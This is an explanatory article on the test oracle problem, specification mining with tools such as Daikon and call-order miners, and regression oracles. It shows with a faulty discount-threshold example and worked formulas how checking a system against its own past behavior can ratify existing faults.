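# Specification mining and regression oracles: judging a system by its own existing behavior

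## Test oracles and where expected behavior comes from

Specification mining and regression testing are ways to check software when nobody has a full statement of what it should do. In specification mining, a tool analyzes a program's code or recordings of its runs and infers rules that the program seems to follow. In regression testing, a tool records the outputs of one version of a program and checks that the next version gives the same ones. Both methods need little besides the program itself, but because they use its existing behavior as the standard, a fault that is already there can pass as correct. People who evaluate AI models have the same problem when they infer a model's goals from its outputs or compare a new model with its predecessor.

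When a tester runs a program on a chosen input, the run produces an output but doesn't show whether that output is right. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, describe the missing piece as a mechanism that predicts the expected outcome and compares the actual output with it. Software engineers call this a test oracle, a term that goes back to William Howden's work of 1978. In the broadest sense, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a system's output on a given input is acceptable, such as a written rule, a second program, a file of old results, or a person looking at the screen.

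Suppose a shop wants to give 10% off every order of 10 or more items. The programmer mistakenly writes the condition as "more than 10", so the code gives the discount only on orders of 11 or more.

| Items in the order | Intended discount | Discount the code gives |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | none |
| 10 | 10% | none |
| 11 | 10% | 10% |

At $10 an item, a customer who orders ten pays $100 when the shop meant to charge $90. Every other order size is charged correctly, so a tester who tries only 9 and 11 will miss the bug. A tester who tries 10 will see a total of $100, which looks sensible, and can recognize it as wrong only by knowing the shop's rule. Researchers have made far more progress on finding inputs than on judging outputs. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point to nearly four decades of work on generating test inputs automatically,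 none of which settles how to check the outputs.

### The oracle problem

Much of the early literature on testing assumed that an oracle was available. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, objected that in many cases an oracle is "pragmatically unattainable", a remark that Taromirad and Runeson (2023) quote at the start of *A Literature Survey of Assertions in Software Testing*. Her plainest case is a program written because nobody knew the answer, so the tester has nothing to check its output against. Patel and Hierons give machine learning algorithms as an example. In other cases the right answer is available in principle, but working it out by hand takes too much work. Often somebody at the company knows what the program should do but never wrote it down. Researchers call these difficulties the test oracle problem.

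Barr and colleagues define a test oracle D as a function that takes a record *a* of what a tester did to the system and how it responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. D may be undefined for some records. They also define an ideal oracle G, the "ground truth", which gives the correct verdict for every record. Nobody has G outside trivial cases, but it is used to define two properties of D. D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), meaning that everything D accepts is correct, and complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), meaning that D accepts everything that is correct.

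An oracle copied from the faulty discount code accepts a ten-item order with no discount, which G rejects, so the oracle is unsound. It also rejects a ten-item order with 10% off, which G accepts, so it is incomplete. As a result, the tester will miss the fault, and a later repair will look like a fault.

### Specified, derived and implicit oracles, and human judgment

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. Of these, 317 cover specified oracles, 245 cover derived oracles and 76 cover implicit oracles. The remaining 56 deal with cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge.

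A specified oracle judges a program against a formal specification, which describes the wanted behavior precisely enough for a machine to check. The specification may be a mathematical model, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, or an assertion, which is a true-or-false condition placed in the code. For the shop, the assertion could be "if the quantity is at least 10, the discount is 10%", which would fail on the first ten-item order. The usual problem is that nobody has written the specification. Those that exist go out of date quickly, and some are too abstract to compare with a program's concrete output.

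A derived oracle gets its information from recorded runs of the program, other versions of it, or its documentation. Documentation differs from the other sources because somebody wrote it to state what they wanted. A narrower sense of the term excludes it and covers only oracles built from the system's own runs, its earlier versions or related programs, with no separate statement of what is wanted. This narrower sense is the one that matters for faults that pass as correct, and it includes the oracles used in both specification mining and regression testing. A mined rule is a generalization from the program's own code or runs. A regression oracle is a record of an earlier version and, as Barr and colleagues note, rests on the implicit assumption that the earlier version was fit to be an oracle.

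Some derived oracles are more independent than that. A pseudo-oracle is a second program for the same job, written by another team or in another language. A disagreement between the two signals a fault in at least one of them. If a second programmer had coded the shop's discount from the original rule, the ten-item order would probably have exposed the mistake, unless both programmers made the same one. A metamorphic relation is a property that should hold across several runs of one program. For example, a program's answers for e^0.3 and e^−0.3 should multiply to 1, allowing for rounding, and a tester can check this without knowing either value. Such relations can be too weak to expose a fault, though. The shop's rule and the faulty code both satisfy the relation "a larger order never gets a smaller percentage off".

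An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge that certain events, such as a crash or a memory leak, are nearly always errors. Because it requires no knowledge of what a particular program is meant to do, testers can feed random inputs to almost any program and watch for crashes, a practice called fuzzing. An implicit oracle can't detect the error in the discount code, which returns a wrong price but otherwise runs normally.

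The remaining oracle is a person. An employee who knows the promotion can check the ten-item receipt at a glance, but somebody has to pick it out for them, perhaps from thousands. Most research on human judgment therefore tries to reduce the work by using fewer tests, shorter tests, or more readable inputs. In a group of case studies that Barr and colleagues describe, people judged text inputs faster and more accurately when a statistical language model had guided the generator towards readable strings.

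### Intention, specification and past behavior

When people call a program correct, they may mean that it does what somebody intended, that it conforms to a written specification, or merely that it behaves as it did before. The shop's code is enough to show that these three meanings differ.

The unchanged code matches its past behavior at every order size, including ten, regardless of what the shop intended. Whether it matches a written specification depends on the wording. If the promotion notice reads "10 or more items", the code violates it. If a manager wrote "over 10 items" but meant 10 or more, the code follows the notice but overcharges customers who order exactly 10. If the notice reads "bulk orders", it doesn't settle whether ten items qualify. Once somebody repairs the code, it does what the shop intended, but a regression check will flag the repair because the behavior has changed.

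Such loose wording is common. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gives the example of a request for a function that returns the maximum value in a list. The request sounds complete, but it doesn't specify what the function should return when the list mixes numbers with strings.

A written specification can be wrong about what was intended, but it differs from past behavior because someone who had the intention wrote it. The discount code's recorded outputs came from the code itself, so where the code is wrong, they are wrong too, and comparing the two can't reveal the error. A tester who saves "ten items, no discount" as an expected result has ratified the fault, that is, counted it as correct only because the system already behaves that way.

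A saved test doesn't show where its expected result came from. An assertion that ten items earn no discount looks the same whether the tester took it from a manager's notice or from last week's output. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, therefore sort oracles by what a tester would cite to defend a verdict. They say that an oracle based on the current code catches later changes but misses bugs already present. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) describes the same limit for regression oracles.

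Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and code. In 35 of the studies, the verdict rests mainly on a written description of the wanted behavior. In 17 it rests on the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 on what the LLM learned in training. Seven rely on criteria that a person supplies, five on a separate implementation, and only two on an earlier version. Just over half of the studies, 42, use no outside specification to reach their verdicts. These counts don't measure how often the oracles err. Mughal and Bilal also rank the sources by trustworthiness, but they make clear that the ranking is a conceptual argument, and a bad specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program.

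A test can also take its expected result from the program it checks, even when its author meant the test to be independent. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports a case in an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft in a holding pattern flies a racetrack over a fixed point, and the racetrack should be twice as wide as the aircraft's turn radius. A test measured the width and allowed an error of 6% either way. Canedo checked the simulator's tests by mutation testing, planting small faults in the code and counting how many the tests caught. One fault lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots. Turn radius varies with the square of speed, so the racetrack shrank by about 24%, four times the permitted error. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed, and the expected width shrank by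 the same proportion.

Canedo then took the expected value from published flight procedure, without changing the simulator, and the test caught 8 of 46 planted faults that it had missed before. In the reverse experiment, a sound test changed to take its expected value from the code stopped catching 4 of the 19 faults in its set. The figures come from one system and one author, so they are a poor guide to how common the problem is. The cancellation follows from the arithmetic, and more test inputs would not have helped.

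The gap between behavior and any statement of it is wider with AI models, because developers train behavior into a model instead of writing it out line by line, and no complete statement of the wanted behavior exists to check the result against. The large developers publish partial statements. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document that sets out how its models should behave, and says it cannot write down everything that matters. When training produces behavior that conflicts with the document, OpenAI may change either the model or the document, so the text is not a final statement of what the company wants. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's corresponding document, expect their own text to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in places. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences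 among Language Models* (2025) reports both conflicts between principles and gaps in coverage in such documents. Developers can still test a model against the clear parts. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, do so with 596 prompts on 225 clauses of OpenAI's document, a collection they call small relative to the document's scope. The models they tested complied on between 72% and 89% of the prompts. Where such documents leave the wanted behavior open, an evaluator can use human judgment, the model's own outputs, and those of the previous model.

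## How specification mining turns recorded runs into rules

A recorded output from the shop's discount code covers a single order. To judge an unrecorded order, a tester needs a general rule, which specification mining infers from many runs. In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) present a tool called Daikon as an aid for programmers who must change code whose rules nobody wrote down. Much of the later work builds on Daikon.

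An invariant is a property that holds every time a program reaches a given point. For example, when a sorting procedure finishes, its list is in order. Daikon looks for properties that held in every recorded run and proposes them as general rules, called likely invariants.

### From recorded runs to likely invariants

Daikon first instruments the program by adding code at chosen points, usually the start or end of a procedure. The user then runs the instrumented program on a set of tests. Each time execution reaches one of these points, the added code writes the current values of all visible variables to a file as one sample.

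Next, Daikon tests a fixed list of property types on every variable, pair of variables and triple of variables at each point. For a single number x, the candidates include "x is always 5", "x stays between 1 and 12" and "x is never zero". For two numbers they include orderings such as x ≤ y, and for three, linear relationships such as z = ax + by + c. Daikon also computes quantities that the program may never store, such as the length or sum of a list, and treats them as extra variables. Ernst and colleagues drew up the list from their own programming experience and kept it limited to save running time. Daikon can't report a rule whose type isn't on the list, even if the rule holds in every run.

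Testing a candidate takes little computation. Daikon can determine a, b and c in the linear relationship from three suitable samples. It then checks each later sample against the result and permanently drops the candidate if one doesn't fit.

One of the paper's examples is a function that adds y to a stored number and returns the result. In the recorded calls, y happened to be 1 every time. The surviving candidate rules include that the function returns the new stored number, that y is 1, and that the stored number grows by 1. Only the first is true of the function in general. A single call with y = 5 would have eliminated the other two.

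Many surviving properties are accidents of this kind, so Daikon filters them before reporting. According to Ernst's dissertation, *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* (2000), a reported property must have statistical support, must not link unrelated variables, and must not follow from another reported property.

### The statistical filter

Suppose a program computes x, the difference in whole dollars between the cash in a till and the day's sales. It ranges from −100 to 99, which gives 200 possible values, and zero has never appeared. Daikon has to decide whether "x is never zero" deserves a place in the report. To do so, it calculates how probable the absence of zero would be by chance alone. If x has r equally likely values, one sample misses zero with probability 1 − 1/r, and s independent samples all miss it with probability

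(1 − 1/r)^s

Daikon reports the rule if this probability falls below a limit that the user sets. Ernst and colleagues used 1% in their paper. For r = 200 the formula gives these results:

| Samples, none of them zero | Probability by chance | Reported at a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | no |
| 500 | 8.2% | no |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | yes |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | yes |

The rule first passes at 919 samples. For real use, Ernst and colleagues recommend a much stricter limit than 1%, because a tool that checks millions of candidates would otherwise report thousands of accidental ones. The formula also assumes that all values are equally likely. If zero is possible but rare, the formula understates the probability of missing it, and the tool can report an accidental rule.

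Now suppose that zero is missing because of a fault that makes the program record a difference of $1 whenever the cash matches the sales exactly. The table doesn't change. Daikon still withholds the rule after 100 days and reports it after 1,000, and the statistical support is stronger after 2,000. The filter guards against coincidence, so repetition adds support for a rule produced by a consistent fault just as it does for one produced by correct behavior. The limit only determines whether a rule is worth showing to the user, and Ernst and colleagues warn that it doesn't express confidence that the rule is correct for all inputs.

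### The discount code as input

Suppose a tester runs the shop's faulty code on 2,000 orders, 100 of each size from 1 to 20, and Daikon records the quantity and the discount each time. Small orders get no discount and large ones get 10%, so the rule connecting quantity and discount is conditional. *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2001) explains that Daikon finds such rules by splitting the samples on some condition, looking for properties in each part, and joining the results into an if-then rule where the parts differ.

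If Daikon splits the orders by whether the discount is zero, the orders without a discount have sizes 1 to 10 and those with one have sizes 11 to 20. Daikon uses a separate statistical test for the ends of a range, and reports a limit if the values near the edge each appear about as often as expected and values beyond it never appear. Among the discounted orders, sizes 11, 12 and 13 each appear 100 times and size 10 never does, so Daikon reports 11 as the minimum. The resulting rule is that discounts go to orders of 11 or more.

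By the same test, Daikon would report that no order exceeds 20 items. That limit comes from the tester's choice of orders, and one order of 21 would remove it. The threshold of 11 would remain whatever orders were added, because the code applies it to every order. Another thousand orders of ten items would all be charged the full price, making the threshold look clearer.

Mathematical proof doesn't help here either. Nimmer and Ernst passed Daikon's output to ESC/Java, a checker that tries to prove that a property holds in every possible run of a program. For a 30-line program that tracks sets of numbers, Daikon produced 144 rules, of which 82 could be written in the checker's language. ESC/Java proved 80 of them, and the other two held only because of the particular tests used. Such a checker would fail to prove the shop's limit of 20 items, but it could prove the threshold of 11, since the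 code does follow it.

Mining does make the fault easier for a person to see. An employee who knows the promotion won't read 2,000 receipts, but can read a one-line rule and notice that it has 11 where it should have 10.

### How well Daikon recovers known rules

Ernst and colleagues measured Daikon's accuracy on programs that already had written rules. The programs came from *The Science of Programming*, a 1981 textbook in which David Gries derives small programs from formal specifications. Daikon recovered every formally stated condition in the two chapters they tried.

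One of these programs adds up the numbers in an array. Daikon analyzed runs on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 numbers and found that the result equals the sum, as Gries had specified. It also found that the variable n equals the array's length, a condition the program needs to work but Gries had left out. Daikon reported that n lies between 7 and 13 as well, but this rule described only the test arrays and disappeared when the researchers drew them from a different distribution. The researchers call the exercise a good initial test but not a conclusive one, because the programs were so small. Gries had derived the programs from their specifications, so their behavior matched his intention from the start, and the result can't show how well Daikon works when the two differ.

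In a second experiment, which did involve a fault, two programmers had to add a feature to an uncommented 563-line text-replacement program, using rules that Daikon had mined from 100 of its 5,542 tests. They expected one position in an array to always be lower than another, but Daikon reported only that it was lower or equal. Among the runs where the two were equal, the programmers found some in which the program had gone past the end of a 100-element array, an error that nobody seems to have noticed despite all those tests. Daikon's rule was true of both the faulty and the correct runs, and the programmers found the bug because they compared the rule with their own expectation.

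Ernst and colleagues also looked at 424 student programs written for an assignment on sharing pizza fairly. Programs with higher grades tended to show more of the eight rules the researchers considered relevant. But the researchers had picked those rules from programs with perfect grades, so the standard came from the grader.

More tests make the output more stable. For the text-replacement program, only 2.5% of the two-variable rules differed between 2,000 and 2,500 tests, although the output was less stable in a comparison with 3,000 tests, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. They suggest that the output may be approaching the program's true set of invariants. These are the rules the program actually follows, including rules that reflect its consistent faults.

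### Rules for web services

AGORA+, a tool published by Alonso, Ernst and two colleagues in 2025, applies Daikon to REST APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from web services. The tester usually can't see the service's code, only the requests and responses. AGORA+ records these and uses Daikon to search them for rules, such as "the country code has two characters" or "the service never returns more items than the request allowed".

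In *SATORI*, Alonso, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) measured how many of AGORA+'s rules are right. They took 17 operations from 12 commercial services and labeled the correct rules by hand from the documentation, asking the providers when in doubt. They gave AGORA+ 50 requests and responses per operation and averaged the results over ten such samples. It reported about 789 correct single-variable rules and 238 wrong ones, an error rate of about 23%, and missed 460. With two-variable rules included, the share of wrong rules rose to 31%. For an earlier version, *AGORA* (2023), the share was 19% on a set of 11 operations.

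The error rate depends heavily on the type of rule:

| Type of rule | Correct (average) | Wrong (average) |
|---|---|---|
| The text is a web address | 176.1 | 0.2 |
| The text has a fixed length | 173.9 | 38.6 |
| The number has a certain minimum | 82.5 | 18.9 |
| The text is one of a few specific values | 74.5 | 82.0 |

Fifty responses are plenty for recognizing that a field holds a web address, but a field that showed three values in 50 responses may well have a fourth. Rules about specific values were wrong more often than right, and many of the errors probably come from such small samples. Alonso and colleagues warn that faulty responses can also produce wrong rules, but the counts don't show how many errors came from each cause.

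AGORA+ nevertheless exposed 13 real bugs. To find them, the researchers kept only the rules they had confirmed as correct and checked them against sets of 10,000 recorded requests. A rule mined from 50 correct responses can reveal a fault that affects a few of the 10,000. If the fault affected all 50, Daikon would have no correct responses to learn from.

SATORI, which Alonso and colleagues introduced, uses a large language model to derive rules from a service's documentation, without running the service. Of its rules, 19% were wrong, and it found 18 bugs. It could produce the rule that a latitude is never below −90 even if no recorded response came near that value, while AGORA+ found regularities that nobody had documented. Together, the two tools recovered 90% of the labeled rules.

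*RESTOR* (2026) raises a different objection to mining from runs: a new feature has too little history to learn from. The AGORA+ results suggest that a short history can be enough, but someone still has to run the feature on varied inputs, and its early behavior then becomes the standard for later versions.

### Mining the permitted order of calls

Daikon's rules concern values at a point in the program, but many of the rules that programmers break concern the order of operations. For example, a program must open a file before reading it and close it afterwards. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a tool that learns such rules from recorded calls to a software library.

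The running example is a network server. It creates a socket (an endpoint for network connections), ties it to an address, listens, accepts a connection, reads and writes data, and closes everything at the end. Under one condition, a bug makes the program stop early and leave the socket open. If that condition is rare, nearly all recorded runs still show the right order.

The tool first records every call with its inputs and results. This recording, called a trace, is long and mixes several connections together, so the tool links calls that handle the same object. For example, it links a call that returns connection number 8 to a later call that reads from number 8. The user then names a type of call to study, and the tool collects a limited number of linked calls around each occurrence. Ammons and colleagues call each such group a scenario. The tool also replaces the connection numbers with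 neutral names, so that two connections that went through the same steps look alike.

A learning program turns the scenarios into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a call, and each path from start to finish is a permitted sequence of calls. The program starts with a tree of all the observed sequences and merges states that tend to be followed by the same calls. Because of this merging, the automaton also permits sequences that never occurred in the recordings.

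The last automatic step removes rare paths. The tool calculates how likely a scenario is to follow each arrow at least once, and deletes arrows below a cutoff. It doesn't use raw counts because a call inside a loop may happen thousands of times, while the call that opens every scenario happens only once each time but is no less essential. A person can then inspect what is left.

### The assumption that common behavior is correct

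Deleting rare paths makes sense only if rare behavior tends to be wrong and common behavior right. Ammons and colleagues explicitly assume this, reasoning that a program that has passed some tests mostly uses a library correctly, so its common behavior gives a correct rule even if the program contains bugs. Bodík's project page, *Specification Mining*, compares the procedure to taking a vote.

They need the assumption because the problem has no solution without it. Let I be all possible traces and C the correct ones among them. The miner receives a sample T from I, with no labels to mark which traces are correct, and must find an automaton that generates exactly C. But nothing connects T to C. The same recordings could turn up whatever the correct behavior is, so they give no reason to prefer one answer over another. (Inferring an AI model's goals from its outputs runs into a similar difficulty.)

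Even if T contains only correct traces, no learner can be sure of settling on the right automaton. This follows from a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967, which Ammons and colleagues cite. Any finite set of examples fits both a narrow rule that permits only those examples and a broader rule that permits more.

So they redefine the problem by assuming that some automaton M produces the traces, giving high probability to correct ones and low probability to incorrect ones. The miner must then find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an automaton whose probabilities lie within a distance ε of M's. Even this is too hard to do efficiently in general, so their tool uses a practical learner that comes with no guarantee. A better learner would estimate more accurately how often programs do each thing, but inferring correctness from frequency, the central difficulty, would still depend on the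 assumption about M.

If the server never closed its socket, the mined rule would have no closing step. A correct but rare sequence, such as the recovery from a failed connection, may be lost along with the bugs. Daikon, by contrast, discards a correct candidate if even one faulty run violates it. Neither tool can filter out a fault that occurs in every run, such as the discount code's threshold of 11.

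Ammons and colleagues tried their miner on programs for X11, a system that manages windows on the screen. They concentrated on copying and pasting. A manual gives the rule, in plain English, that a program claiming the current selection must pass along the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that prompted the claim. When they trained the miner on all their programs at once, it failed to find this rule. They had few traces, and several of the programs broke the rule.

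An expert then helped go through 16 programs one at a time. The miner learned a provisional rule from one program that looked sound, and the tool checked each of the other 15 against it. Four passed. Six failed only because the provisional rule was too narrow, and the expert had the miner widen it. The remaining five broke the manual's rule; two had real bugs, and three used the mechanism for purposes the manual didn't cover. The final automaton, with six states and nine arrows, closely matched the manual.

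Eleven of the 16 programs followed the rule, but the miner couldn't extract it from the combined traces. It succeeded after an expert who knew the manual removed the traces that broke the rule. The set was also too small for the tool to remove rare paths automatically, so the expert removed them by hand. When the researchers later compared the tool's choices with the expert's, the two agreed on 22 of 27 states.

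### Mined rules as proposals

Both tools produce output for a person to review. Ammons and colleagues want a programmer to inspect the automaton, correct it and look for errors. Ernst and colleagues accept that Daikon may miss some rules and report incorrect ones, as long as it helps programmers change their code. They also concede that users can't generally tell whether a rule holds only for the chosen tests or more widely.

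That makes the review demanding. For the text-replacement program, Daikon reported dozens of rules at each point, and only some were useful for the task. The reviewer also has to know what the program is for, because a discount threshold of 11 looks as reasonable as one of 10.

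## How a regression oracle checks a new version against an old one

A mined rule generalizes from recorded runs, and a person can read it and object to it. A regression oracle instead keeps the recorded outputs and compares them with the next version's outputs. For the shop, the record could be a list of 20 order sizes with the discount the code gave for each, including "10 items, no discount". The comparison can run without anyone stating a rule or looking at the list.

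Testers do this in several ways, which differ in what they store, how they compare it, and who decides what a difference means.

### Assertions recorded by a tool

Randoop is a tool that writes tests for Java programs. It builds a test by picking a procedure and calling it with values that earlier tests produced, then runs the test. According to Randoop's manual (2024), the tool reports an error if the run broke a general rule for Java objects, such as that every object equals itself. If the run broke no such rule and the test is valid, Randoop adds assertions that the program will keep behaving as it just did. In one example, a test checks whether an empty set contains the number 100. The result was false, so the test asserts that it will stay false.

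Randoop also records exceptions, which Java programs use to report that something went wrong. By default it treats them as correct behavior, because it has no information about which inputs the programmer meant to allow. So if a program rejects a valid input by throwing an exception, Randoop generates a test that requires the exception.

The assertions go into a file of tests, and each later run compares the program's values with the recorded ones. When they differ, a developer has to find out why. Randoop's tutorial (2016) describes a run of about two minutes on part of a library, which produced 9 tests that exposed errors and about 1,062 regression tests. According to Randoop's manual, a typical programmer looks at very few of the tests, and only at ones that fail.

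EvoSuite, another generator for Java, is more selective. *Mutation-driven Generation of Unit Tests and Oracles*, by Fraser and Zeller, describes how to choose assertions by mutation testing, which Canedo used on the air traffic simulator. Their tool plants small faults in many copies of the program, runs each test on the original and the copies, and records returned values and the state of objects. Where a copy gives a different value, the tool proposes an assertion that checks for the original's value. It then looks for a small set of assertions that still exposes every faulty copy the test can detect.

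A common alteration replaces "more than" with "at least", which happens to fix the bug in the shop's discount code. The original gives no discount at ten items and the altered copy gives 10%, so the assertion "ten items, no discount" distinguishes them. The tool treats the original as correct and the copy as faulty, so it selects that assertion, which will fail as soon as somebody fixes the bug.

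Fraser and Zeller expect the tester to catch such mistakes by confirming each assertion, since an incorrect one reveals either a bug or an input that the program was never meant to accept. Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, likewise point out that a fault written into a generated test is found only if the developer recognizes it. But Fraser and Zeller make an exception for regression testing, where the tester needn't confirm any assertions.

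### Saved outputs and characterization tests

A tester can also save a program's whole output as a file. With the Approvals tool, the first run writes a "received" file and the check fails because no approved file exists yet. A person has to approve the output before the tool can compare later runs with it. If a later run differs, according to an article in Methods & Tools, the person can reject the difference and fix the code, approve the new output as the reference, or ignore the difference and stop the tool from flagging similar ones. An employee who knows the shop's promotion might notice a wrong ten-item receipt at the first approval, but probably not on a day with 200 receipts to approve.

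TensorFlow Federated, a machine learning framework from Google, includes a small library for tests of this kind, known as golden tests. Its documentation recommends them for checking the exact wording of error messages, diagnostics and generated code. For most other purposes, it recommends testing specific, documented properties, because a developer can't always tell whether a changed output was expected.

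A saved output can also leave out the part that changed. *Towards Automatic Generation of Amplified Regression Test Oracles* (Duque-Torres, Klammer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small program that stores a list of numbers. Its two tests checked only the sum and the average, and both still passed after a faulty rewrite made the program return the wrong last element. The paper's method exposed the error by storing more of the program's state after each step, such as the first element, the last element and the length, and comparing all of it between versions.

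Michael Feathers uses "legacy code" to mean code without tests. *Working Effectively With Legacy Code* (Feathers, 2002) proposes surrounding such code with tests that treat whatever it did yesterday as correct. These are now called characterization tests.

In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers writes a characterization test for a function that seems to strip formatting tags from text. He first asserts that the function returns nothing when given "plain text", which he expects to be false. The test fails, and the failure message shows that the function returned "plain text". He pastes this value into the test as the expected result, and the test passes. Another of his tests records that the function turns an opening and a closing angle bracket into empty text. Feathers won't call that a bug or a feature without knowing the context, and he advises keeping the test unless somebody establishes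 that the behavior is a bug. The blog post *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes the same recipe from him, with the reminder that the recorded behavior may be neither correct nor desirable.

For the shop, a tester following the recipe could write a test that expects a 99% discount on ten items, see from the failure message that the code gave 0%, and change the expected value to 0%. The tester at least sees the value before recording it, which a user of Randoop normally doesn't. In 2002, Feathers was keen to try generating such tests automatically, since they only need to record what the code does.

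### Running two versions side by side

A tester who still has both versions doesn't need a stored record. They can run both on the same inputs, including ones nobody had thought of when the old version was current. Developers compare AI models with their predecessors in much the same way.

In *DiffTestGen*, Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026) count two versions as different if both finish normally with different outputs, only one ends in an error, or both end in errors of different types. They remove incidental details such as timestamps, and rerun every test to discard those whose results vary even when the code hasn't changed. Their tool found differences in 78.2% of the 463 pull requests (proposed code changes) they applied it to.

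Most of these weren't bugs, since people usually change code to change what it does. *Testing and Verification of Quantum Compilers through Assurance Contracts and Evidence* (2026) defines a fault as a defect relative to a specification, a failure as an observed violation, and a regression as a deterioration from an earlier version that met the requirement. By this definition of regression, the shop's code can't regress at ten items, because no earlier version met the requirement there.

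Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, uses the pull request's description to separate regressions from intended changes. His tool, Testora, uses an LLM to write tests for the changed code, runs them on both versions, and uses an LLM to judge whether each difference fits the stated purpose. One pull request for SciPy, a library of scientific functions, was meant to add support for more kinds of arrays, but it also changed the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description called for that difference, and the developers had accepted the pull request without noticing it. Another pull request altered the last few digits of a different function's result, but its stated purpose was to improve precision, so Testora classified the difference as intended.

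Testora found 30 pull requests with unintended differences. In 19 of them the change had introduced a bug, and in the other 11 it had fixed one by accident. Its classifier is only moderately reliable, with a precision of 58% (the share of its warnings that were right) and a recall of 60% (the share of unintended differences it caught). Hu and colleagues ran the classifier on 70 pull requests where only their own tool had found differences. It flagged seven as regressions, and they confirmed five by hand.

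*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) presents ORION, a tool that first applies fixed rules. For example, it reports a regression if the new version takes at least twice as long as the old one, unless the slowdown comes from the test environment or was an intended trade-off. An LLM then judges the unresolved cases using the change's stated purpose and a list of behavior that should stay the same.

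A person writes the stated purpose of a change, so it can contain information that neither version's output does. But Testora uses it only when the two versions' outputs differ. If both versions charge the full price for ten items, Testora moves on to the next test without passing the case to the classifier, even if the pull request quotes the shop's promotion word for word.

### The four possible cases

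For any one input, the old output is right or wrong, and the new one is the same or different.

| Old output | New output the same | New output different |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Pass: the behavior is still right | Alarm: the change broke something |
| Wrong | Pass: the new version has an inherited fault | Alarm: the change repaired the fault, or produced another wrong output |

An inherited fault is one carried over unchanged from the earlier version. The tester can find an input's column by comparing the two versions' outputs, but must know what the old output should have been to find its row.

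The table applies only when each input has one right output and the requirement hasn't changed. Two compilers can translate the same quantum program into different circuits that are both valid, and a comparison would still flag the difference. If the shop raised its discount to 15%, outputs that used to be right would become wrong, but a comparison with the old recording would still count them as correct.

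Suppose a programmer repairs the discount code by changing "more than 10" to "10 or more". The recorded tests for 9 and 11 items still pass, but the test for 10 items fails with a message such as "expected 0%, but was 10%". Here "expected" refers to the recorded value, so the repair looks like the mistake. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call this a fault-enforcing test, one that passes on the faulty code and fails once the fault is gone. They found such tests in all three projects they studied. The programmer then has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

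To investigate a failure, Randoop's manual suggests that the developer put the suspected procedure back as it was and run the tests again. If they all pass, the developer restores the new version and has Randoop generate a fresh set of tests, which record whatever the new code does. In the shop's case, putting the bug back does make every test pass. This shows that the edit caused the failure, but the tests would also pass if the old code had been right and the edit had broken it.

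Barr and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change by what should happen to the oracle, which they call D₁ for the old version and D₂ for the new one. If a change only corrects faults, they reason, the intended behavior stays the same, so D₁ can serve as D₂. If the change adds a feature, D₂ needs an extra part for the new behavior, and if the requirements have changed, the new part has to override the old one where they overlap. Reusing D₁ after a correction works when D₁ is the shop's written rule, but fails when D₁ is a recording of the old outputs, because the recording includes the behavior that the correction is meant to remove.

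### How many matching outputs are wrong

The four cases can be counted. Suppose the old version of a program is wrong on 10% of inputs. A change repairs a fifth of those and breaks 5% of the inputs that were right. The rest stay exactly as they were. Out of 1,000 inputs, 900 start out right and 100 wrong:

| Old output | New output the same | New output different |
|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 855 | 45 |
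| Wrong (100) | 80 | 20 |

The new version matches the old on 855 + 80 = 935 inputs, or 93.5%, but 80 of those matching outputs (8.6%) are wrong. The other 65 inputs raise alarms, and 20 of those alarms (31%) are caused by repairs. Pradel found a roughly similar share, with accidental fixes in 11 of 30 pull requests, although he had already excluded changes intended as fixes.

The new version is wrong on 80 + 45 = 125 inputs, which raises the error rate from 10% to 12.5%. The comparison catches the 45 new errors but misses the 80 old ones, nearly two thirds of the total.

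In general, let e be the old version's error rate, r the share of its wrong outputs that the change repairs, and b the share of its right outputs that the change breaks. A matching output was either right and not broken, or wrong and not repaired. The share of outputs that match is therefore

M = (1 − e)(1 − b) + e(1 − r)

and the share of matching outputs that are wrong is

W = e(1 − r) / M

Alarms come from right outputs that the change broke and wrong ones that it repaired, so the share of alarms that are repairs is

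er / [er + (1 − e)b]

If the program hasn't changed, r and b are both zero, so M = 1 and W = e. Every output matches, even if the program is wrong on every input, and the share of matches that are wrong is the program's error rate.

The formulas give these results for an old version that is wrong on 10% of inputs:

| What the change does | Outputs that match | Matches that are wrong | Alarms that are repairs |
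|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 10% | no alarms |
| Breaks 5% of right outputs, repairs none | 95.5% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Breaks 5% of right outputs, repairs a fifth of wrong ones | 93.5% | 8.6% | 31% |
| Breaks nothing, repairs every wrong output | 90% | 0% | 100% |

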